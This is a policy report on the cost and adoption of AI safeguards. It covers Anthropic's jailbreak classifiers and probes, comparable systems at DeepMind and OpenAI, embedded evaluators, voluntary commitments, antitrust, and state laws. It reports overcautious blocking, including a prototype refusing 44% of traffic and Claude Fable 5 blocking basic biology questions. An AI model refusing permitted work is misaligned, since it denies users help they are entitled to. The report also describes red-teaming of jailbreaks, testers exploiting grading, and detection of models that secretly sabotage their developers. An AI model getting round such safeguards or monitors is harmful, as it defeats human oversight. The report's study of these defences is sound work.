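Anthropic first tested a prototype by *red-teaming* it, which means having people attack it to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

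The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. Sharma and colleagues thought many of the best scores came from exploiting the grading, and that the answers were less useful than they looked.

But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The team then built new classifiers from a smaller model, greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects and reset the thresholds. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says this increase was not statistically significant.

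The low refusal rate was for rules that covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The paper's human testers had attacked only the prototype, which was too strict to sell.

In a week-long public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours in total attacking classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier than a real attack, because participants could see at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

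### Where the savings came from

The biggest saving came from reusing calculations the main model already makes. As a model processes text, it produces many internal numbers, called activations, which partly reflect what the text is about. A *probe* is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score for how harmful the text seems. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while using almost no extra computing power. They gave only illustrative costs because the real figures were commercially sensitive, and nobody had yet tried to attack the probes directly.

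*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next full system. Further attacks had shown that the old system was vulnerable because neither of its classifiers read the request and the answer together. The team replaced both with an *exchange classifier*, which does read them together. Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier used 50% more computing power than the old pair.

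The team then put a light check in front of the heavy one. The light check reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, so the average cost is:

cost of the light check + (share passed on × cost of the heavy check)

In the first arrangement of this kind, the light check was a classifier that cost about a third as much to run as the heavy one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. Together, the two checks cost about 43% as much as running the heavy check on everything (0.33 + 0.10). A newer model and more efficient software had also cut the cost of the heavy check by about two-thirds.

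In the final system, a probe does the light check using almost no extra computing power and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The average falls to 0.055, about an eighth of the previous figure. A false alarm at this stage uses a little more computing power but doesn't annoy the customer, because the system refuses only after the second check. That check combines the probe's score with the heavy classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination works better than either alone.

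### The running cost of an invented service

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing to run its model, it receives 10 million requests a day, and the old classifiers add 23.7% to its computing cost. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' measurements to this company. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

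| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Added cost per year | Requests refused per day | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | $23.7 million | 7,300 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | $35.6 million | 3,800 | 9 |
| Light classifier, then heavy one | 27.8 | $6.6 million | 3,600 | 9 |
| Probe, then heavy classifier | 3.5 | $0.8 million | 5,000 | 5 |

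Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final system. That would be $1 million a year for this company, a saving of almost $23 million. Part of the fall from 23.7% comes from a change of model, because the 1% was measured on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, which is more expensive, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to its cost. But the new system's cost relative to the old one shows that most of the fall was a real saving.

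The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company reported an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first number came from the small sample in 2025 and the second from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Cunningham and colleagues measured both systems on production traffic, the refusal rate fell about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the version before it.

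The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old system and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four in the final round on average, and one or none by chance about one time in nine. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the reward programme had used considerable effort and automated tools to find some for the version before it. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic made the system far cheaper without making it noticeably weaker.

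### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind developed a similar design to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking every request with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of the service. When a probe handled the clear cases and passed only uncertain ones to a language model, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the uncertainty in the error rates was large. If full checking would double the cost of a service, the combination would add around 2%, a figure the paper does not report. Google has since used probes in its Gemini products.

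Their detectors were much less reliable than Anthropic's appear to be, because a network defender's request can look almost the same as an attacker's. The probe they selected flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks and missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a detector, missed 21% of the disguised attacks but flagged twice as many of the harmless questions. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

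OpenAI has reported that its checks can use much more computing power. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that find material on sensitive subjects and a reasoning model that then compares this material with written policies. In some launches, the reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power, equivalent to adding about 19% to the computing power used for everything else. The system also covers self-harm, images and video, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. It accepts the extra computation partly because staff can change a policy without retraining a classifier.

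No other company has published a compute overhead that would confirm Anthropic's figure. But all three companies chose to run a check that needs little compute on all traffic and a more demanding one on only a small share, so the main way Anthropic reduced its overhead doesn't seem unique to it.

### The work that computing costs leave out

The 1% figure leaves out the work across departments that Karnofsky described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: integration, complaints, exemptions and cloud partners. Probes add to the integration work because each one reads a particular model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe. When customers complain about blocked requests, staff have to work out whether the rules, the training examples or the threshold caused the problem. An exemption for a vaccine laboratory also helps anyone who steals the laboratory's account. If one cloud partner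 doesn't run the classifiers, attackers will use that partner's platform.

Karnofsky says that researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the RSP, and Sharma and colleagues describe their work as part of the company's RSP commitments. An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, tracked decisions across the company that might weaken the protection and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky calls this kind of policy a "forcing function". It doesn't have to be unbreakable, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly linked to safety.

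It is hard to know how much the policy contributed to the result. Karnofsky is judging a kind of policy he helped devise, and there is no similar company without such a policy to compare with Anthropic. Google DeepMind and OpenAI built comparable systems, but they had frontier safety frameworks too.

The order of events also differs from Karnofsky's general argument, in which one company finds a cheap measure and others then adopt it. Anthropic committed to the protection while it was still expensive, switching on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, eight months before it published the cheaper system. Once a company has to pay extra for every answer, it has a strong reason to reduce that cost.

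In February 2026, when Karnofsky questioned whether the result was worth the effort, the computing cost had already fallen, so his doubt is mainly about what else the staff could have done. He does not rank helping novices make chemical or biological weapons among the very worst dangers from AI. He thinks part of the benefit is that the company has learned how to carry out a difficult safety project, which may help it with more serious risks.

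### Refusals rose again with a stronger model

Classifiers that are cheap to run can still cause many refusals. Anthropic had already made its filtering much cheaper when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Fable 5 had the hacking abilities of a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release, so the company set its classifiers cautiously. When they flagged a request, a weaker model answered it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, at first, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

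Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would switch to the weaker model, but IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported many complaints, including one from an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology. In August, the company rewrote the biology rules with expert advice and updated the training data. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that these changes cut biology blocks by about 85%. The stronger model still doesn't answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*.

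So for about two months, many people who asked about biology got a weaker model than the one they had chosen. This is a smaller drawback than a refusal, but it may recur whenever a more capable model makes Anthropic more cautious.

### Whether other measures could follow

The research was easier in this case partly because few customers need detailed help with chemical or biological weapons, so a company can draw a fairly clear line around what to block without losing much business. Google's results on cyberattacks and the complaints about Fable 5 show that blocking is much harder when harmless and dangerous requests overlap.

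Anthropic could also measure its progress. It paid people to try to jailbreak each version and counted their successes, so it had some evidence that a cheaper design was not much weaker. A team building a cheap detector for models that secretly work against their developers has no confirmed real cases to test it on. Researchers can train models to be deceptive and use those instead, as Karnofsky recommends, but they can't be sure that a model that became deceptive by itself would look the same. Anthropic's measure was also indirect, because it counted detailed answers to dangerous questions about weapons, and nobody knows how many weapons attacks the classifiers have prevented.

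Probes and light first checks should help most with other measures whose main cost is extra computing for each answer, such as monitoring models for cheating or sabotage. They won't shorten a test that delays a release, or make restricting employees' access to model weights less disruptive.

The research also costs money, and Anthropic has not said how much it spent. If it cost $20 million, the invented company above would recover that in less than a year, but a company with a computing bill of $5 million would save only about $1.1 million a year and would need more than 17 years. Smaller companies therefore depend on larger ones to do the research and publish it. Anthropic published the general design, and Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with an earlier one from Anthropic. But Sharma and colleagues left out some details for security reasons, and anyone who copies the design still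 has to train classifiers for their own model.

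## Getting other developers to adopt a measure and keep to it

A cheaper classifier helps only at companies that run it, and Anthropic can't make its competitors adopt one. The best-documented case of one developer's practice spreading to others is the frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by early 2026 Williams and Freund had counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's.

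Governments also contributed to this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the commitments as promises to manage risks effectively, be accountable for developing AI safely and be open with outsiders, including governments. Some of the 11 companies may therefore have published their frameworks more to keep a promise to governments than to follow Anthropic. Even so, 12 companies have frameworks, fewer than the 16 that signed in Seoul.

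The frameworks resemble one another more in their headings than in their content. According to CSET, industry and outside experts broadly agree on five components: identifying risks, deciding which risks are intolerable, testing models, research on reducing the risks, and internal governance. But companies choose different risks. OpenAI's framework covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by its own models, and automated AI research. Williams and Freund point out that this version dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and no longer mentions hacking, which Anthropic had previously listed only as a capability under assessment. They also knew of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions to go ahead in as structured a way as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.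 Twelve companies have adopted this kind of document, but that count is a poor guide to how many have the same protections.

### How a measure spreads

A developer that publishes its methods or code saves others much of the research. Google DeepMind, for example, could compare its own probes with Anthropic's published one, though it has the expertise to build probes and might have done so anyway. Publication can also reassure cautious executives. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish specifications of how their models should behave, which CSET takes as evidence that disclosing them is commercially viable. But publishing a measure gives a company no extra reason to adopt it if the company doesn't care about the risk.

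Competition for staff gives some companies that reason. When Jan Leike, a leading researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and he joined Anthropic, a rival, the same month. His departure did not save his team. Employees probably have more influence while the company still hopes to keep them. They can also act together, as current and former employees of frontier companies did in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CSET quotes their argument that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they cover illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worry the signatories are not yet regulated.

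Pressure from the press can work faster. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within about a week, OpenAI apologised and released most former employees from the promise. The change needed no engineering, and former employees could tell reporters whether they had been released. But a journalist would find it much harder to discover whether a company had stopped reviewing its logs.

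Industry bodies can spread information that companies won't publish. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, which had six members when CSET wrote about it. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. A member that finds a new kind of jailbreak can warn the others without making it public, but outsiders can't see how often members do this or what they change as a result. CSET suggested that the Forum could also save its members work by dealing with national security agencies for them. But the Forum doesn't reach developers that haven't joined.

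### Promising to match a rival

In version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that a competitor has put more effective protections in place, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at comparable cost. Williams and Freund welcomed this promise and encouraged other companies to make similar ones, because it supports a "race to the top".

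Each condition limits what the promise can achieve. Anthropic will rarely have strong evidence about a protection that a competitor keeps secret, so the promise mostly applies to measures that someone has published or tested independently. The cost condition excludes measures that are cheap for a competitor but not for Anthropic. If a monitoring system adds 1% to a competitor's computing costs but would add 10% to Anthropic's because their models are designed differently, Anthropic would not have to copy it. Someone also has to move first, because if every developer promised to match the others and none did anything new, they would all keep their promises without improving anything.

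Companies can also copy each other when they weaken their commitments. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, without offering more transparency in return. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". Anthropic may not have started this, since OpenAI had given itself room to adjust its requirements in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision.

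### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a developer, examine its models and safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". What followed is a good test of how much of a measure a competitor adopts after promising to match it.

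Anthropic had already worked with METR, which had reviewed several of its Risk Reports. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. A frontier developer can easily afford three weeks of one person's time, but it is harder to decide what evaluators may see and publish. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared that reviewers would leak trade secrets.

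Each side also tried to set the terms of outside assessment in public. On 22 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers let assessors interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that they disclose any redactions and limits on access.

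The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them described their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

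| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
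| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six staff for four months | OpenAI chooses which employees it can freely interview |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
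| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has come fairly close to keeping its promise, at least with METR. It can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. SecureBio and other evaluators have much less freedom, although Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more after its current review.

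OpenAI's version is weaker. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter employees who want to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

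Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz (2026) was less critical in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable investigations and was glad it had done so voluntarily, but he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

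It is debatable whether anyone was forcing OpenAI. The company said publicly that the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed with the US government in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also connected the announcement to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, the Accord, the lawsuit or the Hugging Face break-in, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

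Apollo did win one concession that other evaluators should ask for, the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least be able to see where the gaps are. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

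Better access won't be enough if evaluators have too few people. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

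CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported on 3 December 2026 that the Accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI. Three months after Anthropic's promise, the largest American developers have therefore all committed to some form of outside assessment, though not to the kind of access METR has at Anthropic.

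### Whether companies keep their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people identify AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the public evidence that each company had kept eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

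A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the study counted only what companies had disclosed, and good security teams say little about their defences. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept the promise or ignored it. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that others can verify.

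The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader and more recent. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts rated nine companies, using public data and information from the companies. AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the grades covered six areas: risk assessment, current harms from products, the quality of safety frameworks, existential safety (preventing threats to humanity's survival), governance, and information sharing. No company earned an A in any area. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, reports overall grades of C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, and F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

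These grades partly reflect how much companies are willing to tell the institute. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, so the experts had less information about them. Mistral, which publishes the weights of its models, said that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI. The grades also combine very different things. The institute considers everyone's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", so a developer could carry out all the cheap measures described earlier and still fail that category. The index helps identify laggards, but it doesn't show whether a company reviews its logs.

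xAI is the clearest example of a frontier developer that adopted a practice late. It signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and published a draft framework in February 2025, just in time for the deadline. The draft applied only to unspecified future models that xAI wasn't yet developing. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, missed that date and published one in August. In the index, it fell from fourth place to seventh in 2026, while Meta rose two places to fourth. A company's rank can fall because others improve, but an F leaves little doubt about what the experts thought of xAI's overall record.

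### Recognising adoption in name only

xAI had a framework on paper months before it had one that applied to its models. Several signs can help an outsider spot this kind of adoption:

- The measure applies only to future models, or to a capability level that the company alone decides whether a model has reached.
- The standard is too easy to fail. xAI's framework of August 2025 allowed it to release a model as long as the model lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty.
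- The company changes the standard shortly before it has to meet it, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 requirement on theft by employees.
- Nobody with authority over other departments is responsible for the measure. Anthropic's classifiers needed an executive who could follow decisions across the company.
- Outside reviewers can't say what the company refused to show them.
- The company never reports a problem. A working monitor or reporting channel should occasionally find something, even if it turns out to be minor.

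None of these signs is proof. Anthropic had good reasons to think its original employee standard unrealistic, and a company may have had an uneventful year. But a company that shows several of the signs should have to produce evidence before anyone counts its measure as part of the baseline. Otherwise a legislator may believe that most companies already follow a measure when half of them have only published a document.

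### How to make the request

People who ask a developer to adopt a measure have to decide how precise to be. "Employee-like access" was precise enough to make a headline, but it still left room for OpenAI to offer much less. The Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor is easy to check, but a company could meet it by hiring a weak auditor and giving it little to look at. xAI's honesty threshold shows that an exact number can still be a poor standard. It seems best to be exact about whatever outsiders need to verify and flexible about technique. A commitment to outside evaluation would then specify which systems the evaluator can see, whether it can interview staff in private and who can stop it publishing. A commitment to use a classifier would specify which attacks the system must withstand and how often, but let engineers decide whether to use a probe. Karnofsky favoured vaguer commitments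 because they leave developers free to improve their methods, and this approach keeps much of that freedom.

When asked privately, a company can discuss trade secrets and admit weaknesses, and its executives can agree without appearing to give in. If they refuse, however, nobody else finds out. Outsiders can hold a company to a public promise. NPR and Mowshowitz could show that OpenAI's programme fell short only because Altman had described in public what he would provide. METR used both approaches in October, publishing its proposed terms while it negotiated with developers. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in them, although Reuters did not say why. Employees of an indifferent company will usually do better in private, since public criticism could lose them the goodwill they need to do their work.

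It also matters whether the request goes to one company first or to all of them together. A company that moves first can work out the details and set a demanding example, as Anthropic did with METR. But it also bears the early costs, and its competitors can copy the name of the measure without the substance. If everyone is asked together, no company has to fear falling behind alone, but the wording has to suit the least willing signatory. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, for example, but did not produce a usable framework on time. For a measure that costs very little, it makes sense to get one company to show that it works, and then ask the rest to accept at least the same terms. An expensive measure may need all of them from the start, which can raise a legal problem.

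### The antitrust limit

US competition law forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and other countries have similar rules. If the leading developers agreed not to release any model above a certain capability for six months, customers would get fewer new products. A court could treat this as an agreement among competitors to restrict supply, even if the developers wanted the time for safety work.

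Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

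Most of the cheap measures carry far less legal risk. Developers that share a method for detecting jailbreaks, or report a security hole to one another, aren't agreeing to sell less or charge more. A company can also decide on its own to copy a competitor's safeguard. Anthropic's matching promise is safer than a joint agreement because Anthropic made it alone and no competitor had to promise anything in return. Campaigners should be more careful when they carry messages between companies. If a campaigner tells each developer that it need only delay a release if the others do, and they all accept, a court may find that they made an agreement even though they never met.

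Developers can partly avoid this problem by working through standards bodies, which bring companies and outside experts together to write technical standards. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such a standard against any harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested companies from biasing it. The procedure had failed in that case because makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product, and the court let the verdict against Allied Tube stand. A 2004 law also limits the damages that standards bodies can owe, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

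A standard for testing models or keeping logs would fit this pattern well. A standard that bars developers from training certain models would be more useful if the risks are high, but would look much more like an agreement to restrict supply, even if a standards body wrote it. Large developers could also use an expensive standard to keep out smaller competitors, so the standards body needs members who have no stake in the result.

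A government body could provide some of that independence. CSET wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to develop best practices with industry and outside experts. These would include guidance for a company that feels pressure to release a model above its own risk threshold because competitors may release similar ones. Each company could follow the guidance without an agreement with the others. But the government body needs to be independent too. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the same department, had been told to report informally to a White House office. If developers see that center's standards as political, they will have less reason to follow them once the administration changes.

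## Turning common practice into law

A developer can drop a voluntary measure whenever it becomes inconvenient, and developers that agree to adopt a costly one together may break antitrust law. A statute avoids both problems because it binds every company it covers without requiring them to make a deal. Existing practice can make such a statute easier to pass by showing that a measure is feasible, supplying wording, lowering the cost of compliance, and giving some companies a reason to want the law.

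When several companies already carry out a measure, lobbyists can't easily claim that requiring it would cripple the industry. California's legislature relied on this in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the act as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. In the act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature said that the major developers had already established the use and publication of safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same sentence.

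Legislators drafting a duty to set capability thresholds or protect model weights can also start from the wording of documents in which companies have described doing so. Once one state has written a law, others can copy it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois now use the same core template.

A law that follows existing practice costs careful companies little extra. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, but developers can comply by including the same information in their system cards. Companies that already published detailed system cards mainly had to check that nothing was missing.

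Companies that already pay for a safety measure also have a reason to want the law to require it of their rivals. If one developer spends $20 million a year on tests and its competitor spends nothing, a law that requires both to test removes the competitor's advantage and costs the first developer almost nothing. Anthropic supported SB 53. According to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*, it also endorsed a similar bill in Illinois in 2026, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said the bill formalised several measures that leading companies already followed. Companies may have other motives, such as wanting the same rules everywhere or hoping to head off a stricter bill. A company that only wants to bind its rivals has no reason to want a law stricter than its own practice.

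### Custom as evidence of reasonable care

Common practice can also gain legal force without a new statute. People injured by a company's carelessness can sue it for negligence, and the court must decide whether the company took reasonable care. American courts accept an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care required, but not as conclusive proof.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radio receivers lost barges full of coal in a gale off New Jersey. With working radios, their masters would have heard the storm warnings and taken shelter. Judge Learned Hand found that only one tug line supplied its boats with radios, so the owner had broken no general custom. He still held the owner liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

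In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), custom counted against the defendant. A tenant in New York was badly cut when his shower door, which was made of ordinary glass, shattered. He showed that landlords had commonly used safety glass for years. New York's highest court held that a jury could take this as evidence of negligence, though the jury still had to decide whether the custom was reasonable. (It ordered a new trial because of a different mistake.)

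Suppose a terrorist jailbreaks a model and uses its help to make a chemical weapon. If most frontier developers run classifiers and the model's developer did not, survivors who sue can cite the common practice as evidence that the developer was careless. If no developer runs them, survivors can still argue, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry was careless.

Their argument is stronger if the safeguard is cheap. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose classifiers would cost a developer $5 million a year, including staff time and lost customers, and would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. They would prevent an expected loss of $10 million a year,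 so a developer that didn't use them would be negligent under Hand's test. In a real trial, the two sides would argue at length over the one-in-a-thousand estimate.

The new state laws leave this route open. New York's RAISE Act does not let private citizens sue over violations of the act, but it preserves their rights and remedies under other laws. A published safety framework could then help show what the industry considered reasonable.

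Negligence law has serious weaknesses for enforcing a baseline. Nobody can sue until someone has been hurt, and plaintiffs must show that the missing safeguard would have prevented or reduced the harm. They also can't rely on a custom that companies keep secret, so a developer's lawyers have another reason to advise against publishing its safety practices.

### The published safety framework

The safety framework is the clearest example of a company practice that became law. Most of what METR proposed in 2023 reappeared in the commitments that companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would explain in its framework the thresholds at which it considered risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below them. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system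 at all" if they can't reduce the risks enough.

Later that year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made a similar restriction compulsory. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the earlier bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors. If a model caused serious harm, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. Newsom vetoed the bill and commissioned an expert report, which became the basis for SB 53.

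Most of SB 53's duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law does not set a minimum standard for any of these.

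The committee also listed the concessions legislators had made to opponents of SB 53. They had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They had also made companies' assessments of the risks from internal models confidential. A company must now report the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury.

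New York followed a similar path. In June 2025, its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing models that posed a risk of critical harm, as summarised in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but negotiated an amendment that she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the ban and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, replaced much of the text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

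New York made some parts of its law stricter than California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers will pay its costs. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

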